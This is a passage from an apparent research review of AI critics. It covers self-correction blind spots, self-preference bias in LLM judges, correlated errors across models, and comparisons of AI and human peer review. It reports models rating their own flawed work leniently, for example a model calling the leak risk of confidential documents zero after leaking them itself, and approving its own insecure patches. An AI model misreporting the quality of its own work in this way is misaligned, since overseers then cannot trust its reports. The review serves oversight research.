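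The two conditions also differ in where the error appears in the conversation. A model that receives an error from the user has to start a new reply, whereas one whose own reply already reads "The answer is 3" can stop there. Some of the 64.5% may therefore reflect a habit of stopping after an answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the speaker from the position in the conversation, and so makes claims about conversational role rather than authorship.

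Other experiments give mixed evidence about whether role matters. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) describes agents that did not mention a wrong claim in their own reasoning, even when they went on to reach the right answer. When the researchers repeated the claim as a user's message or a calculator's output, the agents pointed it out and rejected it. This matters for critics because a model that works around an error without mentioning it doesn't help a rater find it. But repeating the claim also gave the agents a second look at it, which may have helped by itself.

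*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found no such advantage for other people's errors. It gave agents a wrong hint, placed either in the user's message or in the agent's own turn. The agents adopted the user's hint 7 percentage points more often, but when the wording was the same in both places, the average difference was zero, give or take 6 points. One model still adopted the user's hint more often, and another still favored its own. Adopting a hint is a different task from correcting a calculation, but the result shows that small differences in wording can look like an effect of who is speaking.

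### Errors that the models really made

Tsui also collected uncorrected errors that three models with seven or eight billion parameters had made on mathematics problems and factual questions. When a model was given its own error in a user's message, it reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, recovered from 65.2% of the planted school mathematics errors in a user's message, but from 9.9% of its own errors on a collection of mathematics problems.

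The 64.5% and the 4.3% to 10.8% have different denominators. With planted errors, models lost 64.5% of their demonstrated ability to recover when the error was in their own reply. Of the natural errors they had already failed to correct, models corrected 4.3% to 10.8% once the errors appeared to be someone else's.

The blind spot formula is no use for natural errors. The researcher selects these errors because the model left them uncorrected, so the model's accuracy is zero by definition when they appear in its own reply. If the model recovers from even one of them when it appears in the user's message, the formula gives a blind spot of 100%.

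Many of the 89% to 96% of errors that stayed uncorrected may have been on problems too hard for the models. When Tsui left out the two hardest sources of mathematics problems, the models corrected 10.5% to 12.5% of their errors instead of 6.1% to 9.9%. This fits the explanation but does not rule out that the models had knowledge they failed to apply in either position.

Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. That bound is uncertain, because a model that sees its error in a user's message also gets another attempt at the problem, and some of those attempts may succeed by luck. The samples were also small, with 76 to 274 errors each.

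### Proposed causes and remedies

Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to training data. Developers usually train chat models on polished answers, in which the writer seldom makes a mistake and then corrects it. In five common training sets of this kind, the median example had none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "however" or "hold on". In two large sets of text by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. These counts exaggerate the difference, because reasoning models write much longer texts and "but" counted as a correction word.

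A training experiment gives better evidence. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short pieces of reasoning that included corrections, and the blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Fewer than 2% of the pieces were about mathematics, yet the model also recovered from more mathematical errors, so it probably learned a general habit of correcting itself.

The 76.0% figure slightly overstates the improvement, because the trained model also became worse at correcting some of the user's errors. On school mathematics, its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% on errors in its own reply but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% on the user's errors. The blind spot on school mathematics fell from 97% to 35%, but it would have fallen only to 44% if accuracy on the user's errors had stayed the same.

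Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot on average. However, Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without this reasoning, still had the blind spot when it was switched off. Qwen3-32B recovered from an average of 4.5% of the errors in its own reply without reasoning and 89.4% with it. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model trained on corrections will correct itself in every mode.

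The simplest remedy is to add "Wait" after the error, which reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. "But" and "However" helped less. These words probably work because they often come before a second thought in ordinary text, so the model continues with one.

Every item in Tsui's test contains an error, so the results do not show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer. This gap is serious because a developer who adds the word automatically does not know which answers are wrong. Theron's artificial low confidence ratings, which may work in a similar way, helped after wrong steps and hurt after correct ones.

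Tsui also looked for the blind spot inside two small models. For each error, Tsui recorded the model's activations at the end of the wrong text, once with the error in the user's message and once with it in the model's own reply. The average difference between the two gives a direction in activation space that marks conversational role. Subtracting a multiple of this direction while the model reads its own error moves the activations towards what they would be if the error were the user's.

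Moving the activations in this direction raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9% to 31.4%, while a random direction of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. The role signal therefore seems to cause some of the failures. But accuracy was still less than half of the model's 65.2% on the user's errors, and moving the activations too far made it worse at correcting trivial errors. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work in some other way. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) instead proposes that the failures come from how an error's influence spreads through the model's attention as it writes.

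### Training on injected errors

If models lack practice in correcting themselves, a developer might provide it by inserting errors and corrections into training solutions. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* tested this on three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four wrong steps, each followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the right step. The models learned to produce the sentence and the correction, but training did not reward them for producing the wrong step.

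The researchers then cut solutions off just after their first error and let the trained models continue. Some errors came from the program that had made the training errors. Others came from a twin of each model, trained on the same tasks with only correct solutions, so they were mistakes the model itself would tend to make.

| Model and task | Recognised injected errors | Recognised natural errors |
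|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Recognising an error did not always lead to a correction. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of injected errors but only 40% of natural ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the wrong step a quarter of the time. Overall accuracy rose by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku it rose by about 10 points for two models and not at all for the third.

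Unrealistic training errors do not explain this. When the researchers drew 10,000 injected errors for each of 100 natural multiplication errors, the exact natural error appeared at least once in more than 95% of cases. They conclude that the models had learned to correct errors where the program put them, but not where the models themselves go wrong. This makes sense, because a random error often falls on a step the model can easily do, while a natural error falls on a step where the model gives the wrong result the highest probability, and it may do so again when it checks.

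These findings are compatible with the 76.0% reduction that Tsui achieved by training on corrections, because Tsui measured the improvement on errors that the tested model had not made. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* also found large improvements on such errors, and the failure appeared only on errors the model was prone to make. Both experiments therefore support the view that a model's skill at correcting planted errors is a poor predictor of how it handles its own.

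They would conflict only if Tsui's trained model also corrected most of its own natural errors, and the 76.0% does not show that it did. The model might do somewhat better than the multiplication models, since its training text came from reasoning models correcting real mistakes. After training, it recovered from 23.2% of the natural errors another model had made in harder mathematics, up from 2.0%. The small R1 model that Phan and colleagues tested had learned from similar text, but it recovered from only a small share of its own errors.

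### Judging one's own finished work

A critic comments on a finished answer instead of continuing it, so it is more direct to test whether models judge their own work too leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had models write patches for real software problems and rate how likely each was to be correct. The project's tests then showed which patches worked. A model rated its patch in the same reply, in answer to a follow-up question, or in a new conversation where the patch appeared in the user's message.

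When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, it rated a working patch above a failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it gave the ratings in answer to a follow-up question, and to 89% when it gave them in the same reply as the patch. In those two formats, ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, so the new conversation did not just make the model harsher about everything. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the figure was 99% in all three formats. A developer who tested a critic only on another model's code would miss the problem.

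The effect could be much larger in individual cases. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. In one set of tests, models were five times as likely to approve their own insecure patches when the conversation showed they had written them. More reasoning did not consistently help.

Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model in words that it had written a patch typically changed its rating by no more than half a point out of 10. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also found a small shift. Ten models chose sets of ingredients for a story and then rated one another's choices on a seven-point scale. A set labelled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher than one labelled "another language model", whoever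 had really chosen it. Chae and colleagues had enough ratings to establish that the shift was real, and found a smaller one in the overall scores of research proposals.

Without labels, the models in Chae and colleagues' experiment did not favor their own choices of story ingredients once the researchers accounted for quality and for how strict each model was. The researchers excluded two models from this comparison because those models gave nearly everything the same scores. However, story ingredients have no right answer, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model would overlook a factual error.

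Questions with right answers let researchers separate a model's leniency toward its own answers from the difficulty of the question. A model that prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one may be unable to tell which is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much less often the judge chose the replacement.

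In one comparison on reading comprehension, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answer 33.5% of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers even more often. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent preference for a model's own answers remained after accounting for how often it chose other models' wrong answers. Some larger models still clearly preferred their own. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answer 65.4% of the time, 23.3 points more than it chose other models' wrong answers. The judges in this experiment are old, and this pattern suggests that the small average may understate the preference in stronger models.

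Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found self-preference bias in a more recent model, GPT-5. Twelve models read programs and predicted whether each would pass particular software tests. On tests that the programs failed, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to predict a pass for its own programs as for an unrelated model's. The ratio was between 0.8 and 2.2 for ten of the other models and about 6 for the remaining one. GPT-5's ratio does not show how often it was wrong, because error rates of 20% and 1% on those tests would give the same ratio as 2% and 0.1%. Overall, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct.

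GPT-5's programs may fail in ways that are harder to see, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all twelve models judged them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. But GPT-5 may misread a problem in the same way when it writes a program and when it judges that program. Other models would not share that misreading, so grouping by average difficulty would not reveal it. GPT-5 would then appear lenient even if it were applying its usual standard.

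Hiding the author's name does not stop models from favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own medical answer higher than outside models ranked it, and revealing who had written the answers slightly reduced this preference. The models must have been responding mostly to the answers themselves, whether because they recognised their own style or because they agreed with what they would have written.

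### What a critic gains from seeing the answer as someone else's

When a critic is the same model that wrote the answer, the developer should put the question and answer in the user's message of a new conversation, without saying who wrote the answer. This takes almost no effort. Many critics already receive answers this way, so the advice applies mainly to systems that ask a model to review its previous reply. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) also recommends reviewing in a separate session, though it does not measure the blind spot directly.

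The benefit of presenting a model's error as a user's depends on why the model made it. If the model that wrote the faulty path check had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it, it may well object when the function appears to be a user's. If it lacked the knowledge, the developer still needs external feedback or a critic built from a model that has it.

The available measurements suggest very different benefits. Changing the apparent author led the small models that Tsui tested to correct at most about a tenth of the errors they had previously left uncorrected. GPT-5 separated its working patches from its failing ones almost perfectly when it rated them in a new conversation. Stronger models probably have more unused knowledge to recover, but rating a patch is also easier than identifying its flaw and correcting it, and the failing patches may have been easy to recognise. In the experiment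 by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 appeared lenient towards its own programs even though the prompt did not say who had written them. A developer therefore has to test such a critic on natural errors by the model it is built from, because planted errors and other models' errors can both make it look better than it is.

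## Comparisons of what AI critics and human experts each find

Researchers can have AI critics and human experts review the same work separately, then ask other experts to judge every criticism. They don't have to decide in advance which flaws count, as they do when they plant flaws or collect retractions. This method reveals real flaws that only one side raised, but not those that both missed.

### Reviews of 82 scientific papers

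*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares what AI and human reviewers found in 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals had published the human reviews, and the pre-review manuscripts were public, so the AI reviewers could read the same versions as the human reviewers. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, running as agents with access to the supplementary files, figures and submitted code. They could search the web, except for the sites most likely to hold the published paper or its reviews.

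The researchers divided the reviews into individual criticisms, and 45 scientists from matching fields spent 469 hours rating all 2,960. The scientists first judged whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2, and if it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether it had enough evidence. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The last column below gives the share of criticisms that were correct, had a significance rating of 2 and had enough evidence. All figures are averages across papers.

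| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Well supported | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human is unlikely to be due to chance, while the other two models showed no statistically significant difference from that human. The AI reviewers made more incorrect or unclear criticisms than the best humans, but their correct criticisms were more often important. Newer models have since replaced these, so the exact rates are dated.

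The AI reviewers had an advantage in these rates because they were told to raise at most five criticisms and only significant problems, whereas the humans wrote 8.8 on average and could include typos and small requests. GPT-5.2's criticisms were better on average, but the top-rated humans supplied about twice as many that passed all three tests (544 versus 259 in the pooled ratings). Two scientists who rated the same criticism chose the same significance level only 60% of the time, so those ratings are fairly subjective.

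The AI reviewers also made criticisms that no human had made. These were about 26% of their total, and 82% of them were correct. Some came from reading the code, which human reviewers seldom have time to do. In reviewing a study of protein interactions, GPT-5.2 found that the program used the test data to choose its best version, so the reported accuracy could be too high. A scientist confirmed this and added that the program misleadingly named the score `best_valid_f1`, as if it came from separate validation data. Another scientist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had checked a paper's equations against its code, and admitted to not doing this regularly because it takes too long.

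### Human criticisms that the AI reviewers did not make

Kim and colleagues also measured how many of one human reviewer's criticisms another reviewer had made. They counted a loose match when two reviewers criticised the same part of a paper, and a strict match when they made the same criticism of it. For example, if one reviewer says a figure lacks error bars and another says its colours are hard to tell apart, that is only a loose match.

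| Compared with one human's review | Same part of the paper | Same criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Another human | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| One AI reviewer | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| Three AI reviewers together | 83.0% | 46.3% |

For more than a third of the human criticisms, at least one AI reviewer commented on the right part of the paper but none made the same point. A rater who reads a comment about a figure's colours might look at the figure and notice that error bars are missing, but the comment does not help them notice this. A "part" can also be as large as a section, so 83.0% does not mean that the AI reviewers nearly found the flaws.

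Some of the human criticisms were wrong or trivial, so the other 53.7% is not a miss rate. A second human also repeated only about a quarter of a colleague's criticisms, no more than a single AI reviewer did. The human criticisms that passed all three tests are more informative. One AI reviewer made 36.3% of these and the three together made 59.2%, so about 41% appeared in none of the AI reviews. The papers had too few human reviewers to show whether three more humans would have done better.

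### How much the limit of five criticisms matters

The three AI reviewers together wrote about 12.7 criticisms per paper, compared with 25.8 from three humans. If each AI criticism matched only one human criticism, the AI reviewers could cover only about half of the human ones, however capable they were. One AI criticism can match several human ones, so coverage could exceed half, but writing fewer criticisms must have lowered it.

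When Kim and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's limit from five criticisms to fifteen in a test on 78 papers, it made 42.3% of the humans' best criticisms, up from 26.6%. Some of the flaws it had missed were therefore ones it could describe but had left out. It had averaged only 3.6 criticisms under the lower limit, so it seems to have treated the limit as a hint about how much to write. The radiology models that Shin tested likewise left out findings that they reported when the request was broader.

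Even with a higher limit, though, GPT-5.4 left out 58% of the missing criticisms. OpenAIReview, a public service built on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote 18.6 criticisms per paper and covered 41.0%. The researchers' own system, using the same model, covered 39.0% with only 4.7 criticisms per paper. The two systems differ in other ways, but writing four times as many criticisms evidently did not bring the service much closer to the human reviewers.

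Newer models did not consistently cover more either. With a limit of five, coverage fell from 32.3% for GPT-5.2 to 26.6% for GPT-5.4, and from 37.7% for Gemini 3.0 Pro to 13.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It barely changed between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. The newer GPT and Gemini models also wrote fewer criticisms, which may partly explain their lower coverage.

On this benchmark, an AI judge replaced the scientists in rating the AI reviewers' criticisms and was much more lenient, passing 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms when the scientists had passed 60.0%. The benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a higher limit adds no false alarms, even though the judge passed a slightly larger share of GPT-5.4's criticisms after the limit was raised.

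### What the scientists criticised in the AI reviews

The scientists also commented on the reviews, and Kim and colleagues sorted 260 complaints about the AI reviewers into 16 kinds. The most common kind, with 54 complaints, was that the AI did not know what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle-physics paper for not publishing all the settings an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. The scientist agreed that the settings were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because CERN keeps such material internally and does not expect authors to release it. Claude Opus 4.5 called the models in an ecology paper weak because their main variables explained only 5% to 36% of the variation. The scientist replied that the AI "does not understand how hard ecology is" and that 36% was impressive.

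Another 46 complaints were that a criticism was too harsh or demanded too much. GPT-5.2 asked for a complete fitting recipe and a sensitivity analysis for an optics experiment. The scientist found this excessive because the paper shared its data and averaged repeated measurements. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a brain-imaging study used gene data from healthy people to explain changes in patients. The scientist accepted the point but called it unconstructive because the researchers could not realistically fix the problem. That is a fair complaint about advice to authors, but a rater deciding whether a conclusion is sound would still want to know about the problem.

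In 37 cases, the AI reviewers reported something missing that was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 claimed that a study of future air pollution in China did not correct a known bias in its data, but the manuscript described a correction and gave its equation. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to how much material is spread across the manuscript, supplementary files, code and web pages. When an agent runs out of room, it summarises what it has read and can lose details. Other cases may have a simpler cause. Gemini 3.0 Pro reported that a brain-scanning paper did not describe its imaging methods, and the scientist thought the AI had been confused because that passage had no heading of its own.

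Most of these complaints are about what the AI reviewers wrote, so they explain false alarms better than misses. But the two may be connected. A reviewer that uses one of its five criticisms on a routine request for more data has one fewer for a flaw that only a specialist would notice. A reviewer that does not know a field's conventions will probably also overlook violations of them. Testing this would require taking the human criticisms that the AI reviewers left out and sorting them by the knowledge needed to make each one.

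### Why three AI reviewers add less than three humans

Another 28 complaints were that the three AI reviewers repeated one another. In a paper on machine-learning models of atoms, all three objected to the same comparison, in which the new method was trained on 133 examples and the older one on 133,500. One said that training and test examples might be too similar, another that the comparison used only one amount of training data for each method, and the third that nobody had trained the older method on 133 examples. The scientist who made the complaint considered these points very similar and noted that the AI reviews together left out many substantial points that a human had raised.

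To measure the repetition, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper. After they corrected for GPT-5.4's errors, the two criticisms were the same in 20.9% of pairs from two different AI reviewers, 3.4% of pairs from two humans, and 5.1% of pairs from a human and an AI.

The gap between 21% and 3% is partly due to review length, since the AI reviews were about half as long as the human ones. If two reviewers write four criticisms each and share two, two of the 16 possible pairs match, or 12.5%. If they write eight each and share four, each still repeats half of the other's review, but only four of 64 pairs match, or 6.3%. The human figure is also uncertain, with a margin of error from 0% to 7.7%, because the correction removed nearly half of the apparent matches.

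The difference is smaller when counting criticisms instead of pairs. In 53 papers with three human and three AI reviews each, about 76% of AI criticisms matched one in another AI review, while about 55% of human criticisms matched one in another human review. The 55% figure may be too high, since longer reviews give the judge more chances to report a false match.

Kim and colleagues then simulated panels of three reviewers:

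| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Raised by only one reviewer | Raised by only one and passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| Two humans, one AI | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
| One human, two AIs | 17.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

Replacing one human with an AI did not lower the figure in the last column, and replacing two lowered it only a little. Replacing all three cut it by more than half. The column leaves out any flaw that two reviewers raised, however serious, so a panel of three AIs gives an author more than 1.8 useful points. The column is better read as a measure of what a panel would lose if it had fewer members.

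An AI filter made the loss worse. When GPT-5.4 removed the criticisms it classified as weak, the number of good criticisms that only one reviewer had made fell by about half for three humans (from 3.9 to 1.9) and by a third for three AIs (from 1.8 to 1.2). The AI criticisms came with quotations and explanations, which may have helped them pass the filter. A developer who uses one model to screen comments before raters see them could lose the comments that other models are least likely to make.

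The coverage figures also show that the AI reviewers tended to miss the same criticisms. One AI reviewer made 36.3% of the humans' best criticisms. If their misses were independent, three would have made about 74% (1 − (1 − 0.363)³), but they made 59.2%. Some of this shortfall would occur with any reviewers, because some flaws are hard for everybody to find. On the other hand, the second and third AI reviewers may have helped partly by adding more criticisms, as GPT-5.4 did on its own when it was allowed to make more.

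### Shared errors in forecasts and exam questions

Models also share errors on tasks with a known answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the stated probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding events whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

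If k forecasters have errors of equal size and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the average of their forecasts is as reliable as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.3. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which would make three humans worth between 1.9 and 2.5.

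But a correlation of 0.77 does not mean that the models shared most of their mistakes in judgment. Suppose every event really has a 50% chance, and two forecasters give probabilities that differ from 50% only by small independent amounts, typically ten percentage points. Both have an error of about −0.5 when an event happens and about +0.5 when it doesn't. Their errors have a correlation of about 0.96, although they share no mistake that anyone could have corrected. The three models did share one apparent bias, since their probabilities were on average 7 to 14 percentage points too high. The formula also applies to averaged forecasts, while raters normally combine critics by reading all their comments, so a panel fails only when every critic misses the same flaw.

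Exam questions give a clearer measure because two models can get the same question wrong in different ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. This matters for critics because a critic that would have given the same wrong answer is likely to accept it.

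Coming from the same company raised the agreement between two models by only 2.2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 6.6 on the second, where sharing a model design added another 7.6. Accuracy mattered more on the first leaderboard, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than two average models did. On the second leaderboard the increase was 5 points, less than the effect of a shared company. Errors in the answer key could explain some of this, because accurate models would tend to give the same right answer and both be marked wrong.

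Two companies may offer the same model under different names. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether similar models judge each other more leniently. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance alone, so the researchers measured only the agreement beyond what accuracy predicts:

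similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Their version also uses the probabilities that each model gives to the possible answers. Nine models then judged answers from 39 models without seeing the answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

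Goel and colleagues also divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. All 130 were open models from 2025 or earlier, and they answered multiple-choice questions instead of writing critiques. If the trend has continued, critics from different developers may have a larger share of their misses in common as they improve, even though each one misses fewer flaws.

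### Whether a critic from another family helps

A model family is a set of related models, usually from one developer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models on nine kinds of problem and compared models that checked their own answers, answers from their own family and answers from other families. They measured the benefit of a checker as

gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (share of all answers that are right).

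If a model is right 60% of the time and 70% of the answers a checker accepts are right, the gain is 10 percentage points. Gains were largest when the checker and the model came from different families, smaller when they came from the same family, and smallest when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family.

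Part of the advantage across families may come from how strong the answering models are. A strong model that checks many other families will mostly see answers from weaker models, which leave more room for improvement and may contain more obvious errors. On difficult mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors more easily in Sonnet 4's answers, the weakest of the three. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did worst on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, even though GPT-5 is from a different family.

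*Verification Mirage* (2026) accounts for this problem in a test on medical image questions. Its statistical model adjusts for how lenient each checker is and how easily other checkers accept each model's errors. Every checker was still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written it, even without being told who wrote it. This is good evidence that developers should avoid using a model as the only checker of its own answers, at least for this kind of question.

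Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured how much a second model improves written critiques. Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently produced 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Claude reviewed them in new sessions, as did GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models. Two reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the 150 errors (about 64), while one review by Claude and one by another developer's model found 56.7% (about 85).

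That is a gain of 14 percentage points for the same number of reviews, and it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using GPT-5.4, whatever family the other critic belongs to. The lightweight Gemini model was no better than the original model, so switching to a different developer's model was not enough on its own to improve results.

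Song also measured the overlap between two reviews by taking all the errors that either review found and calculating the share that both found. The overlap was 52.2% for two reviews by the original model and 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. Different models thus found somewhat different errors, but two reviews by the same model also differed a good deal. The experiment was small, and the records for the original model's reviews lack its raw output. Song excluded one earlier run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the record. Without that run, reviewing in a new session was no longer significantly better than reviewing in the original conversation, which weakens the evidence in *Cross-Context Review* for using separate sessions.

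A second review by the same model can still help if it works differently from the first. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), the checker can compare several attempts, concentrate on one claim, look up new evidence or follow a checklist based on past failures. A checklist could even lead it to a requirement that every attempt had left out. These methods change what the model looks at, so they are most useful for flaws it could recognise but had not examined.

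Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a comparison of physicians' and models' errors on 2,133 medical cases as further evidence that humans differ more from models than models differ from one another. They also warn that this difference can disappear once one party sees the other's answer. In 58 cases sampled from a trial, a model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but 3% when it answered first. A critic should therefore write its critique before it sees the rater's notes.

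Amoei and colleagues propose that before hospitals use a model as a second reader, they check their own cases for how often clinicians and the model are both wrong. In their invented example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases, the model in 7.5% and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.71% of cases, so shared errors are about twice as common as expected, although the correlation φ is only about 0.10. As an example threshold, the researchers suggest rejecting a model if shared errors are more than 1.2 times as common as independence predicts. If the audit is too imprecise to tell, the hospital should check more cases or restrict the model's use. At these error rates, even a pairing with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

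## How raters act when the critic is silent or wrong

The audit that Amoei and colleagues propose compares people and models that worked separately. In ordinary use, the rater sees the critic's comments and may look less carefully at the parts it didn't comment on. If so, the critic's recall understates the harm its misses do.

### What silence costs

Suppose the rater accepts every correct comment. A flaw then escapes the pair only if the critic leaves it out and the rater also fails to find it:

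share missed by the pair = (critic's miss rate) × (chance that the rater misses a flaw the critic left out)

A critic with 70% recall misses 30 of 100 flaws. If the rater misses 40% of those 30, the pair misses 12 flaws. If the rater takes the critic's silence as approval and misses 80% of them, the pair misses 24, even though the critic's recall is the same.

A rater working alone misses 40 of the 100 flaws, so both results are an improvement. But of the 30 flaws the critic missed, the rater would have found 18 alone and now finds only 6. If those 30 are all omissions, the critic has made the rater much worse at finding omissions, even though the total has improved. A weaker critic can make the total worse too. If the critic misses 60 flaws and the rater misses 80% of those, the pair misses 48, compared with 40 for the rater alone.

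A rate of 80% would not prove that the rater had relied on the critic's silence, since some flaws are hard for both. In the earlier example with a φ of 0.5, the rater missed about 77% of the flaws that the critic missed, without seeing its comments. To measure reliance, researchers have to compare raters with and without the critic on the same flaws. They could test it directly by taking a critique that names a known flaw, deleting that comment, and checking whether raters who read the shortened critique find the flaw less often than raters who read no critique.

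None of the experiments below did this. Saunders and colleagues found gains from critiques of summaries, but their results also combine flaws the critic named with flaws it left out. Contractors removed some of CriticGPT's hallucinated bugs, but that finding is about wrong comments, not missing ones.

Most experiments that distinguish between an assistant's right and wrong outputs used assistants that give an answer, a score or a verdict, so they measure how people respond to a wrong statement. An omitted flaw may be harder to handle, because the rater sees nothing to doubt. But a list of flaws does not include a claim that the rest of the answer is sound, so raters may be more likely to keep searching after reading one than after reading a favourable verdict.

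### Planted errors in an AI's scores

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos by raising or lowering some of its scores by at least two points on a 1-to-5 scale. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on the same scale for ten aspects of quality, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the judge's score and explanation for each aspect, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. After the researchers dropped the changes that nobody could check from the video alone, 26 errors remained, of which 9 were too high and 17 too low.

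A score that is too high hides a weakness, so it is the closest equivalent to a critic's miss, while a score that is too low resembles a false alarm. (Dong and colleagues use "false positive" for undeserved praise, so their labels are reversed.) If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as a catch, the experts caught 51% of the scores that were too high and 40% of those that were too low. They also gave a 1 or 2 to 10% of the judge's correct scores.

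The difference between 51% and 40% is weak evidence that misses are easier to catch than false alarms. It comes from only 9 planted scores in one group and 17 in the other. The experts also caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, so a different mix of error sizes in the two groups could produce the same gap.

The 51% figure probably overestimates how often raters would notice a critic's omission. The form took the experts through every aspect in turn, so a hidden weakness appeared as an explicit claim they had to accept or reject. The instructions also warned them to verify the judge's output, and they had already formed their own opinion of each video.

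Whether the experts noticed an error also had little to do with whether they acted on it. They revised 21% of their scores where the researchers had planted an error and 17% where the judge was right. Reluctance to revise protects raters from bad advice but also keeps them from using good advice. The judge flagged a biology video in which the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, an explanation all 12 experts had accepted as essentially correct.

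The judge seemed to help overall. On aspects with no planted error, the experts' average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But one researcher had set the reference scores after reading the judge's comments. Against references based only on the experts' first scores, the improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points, and some of that may come from scoring the same videos twice.

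### Verdicts, reasoning and evidence

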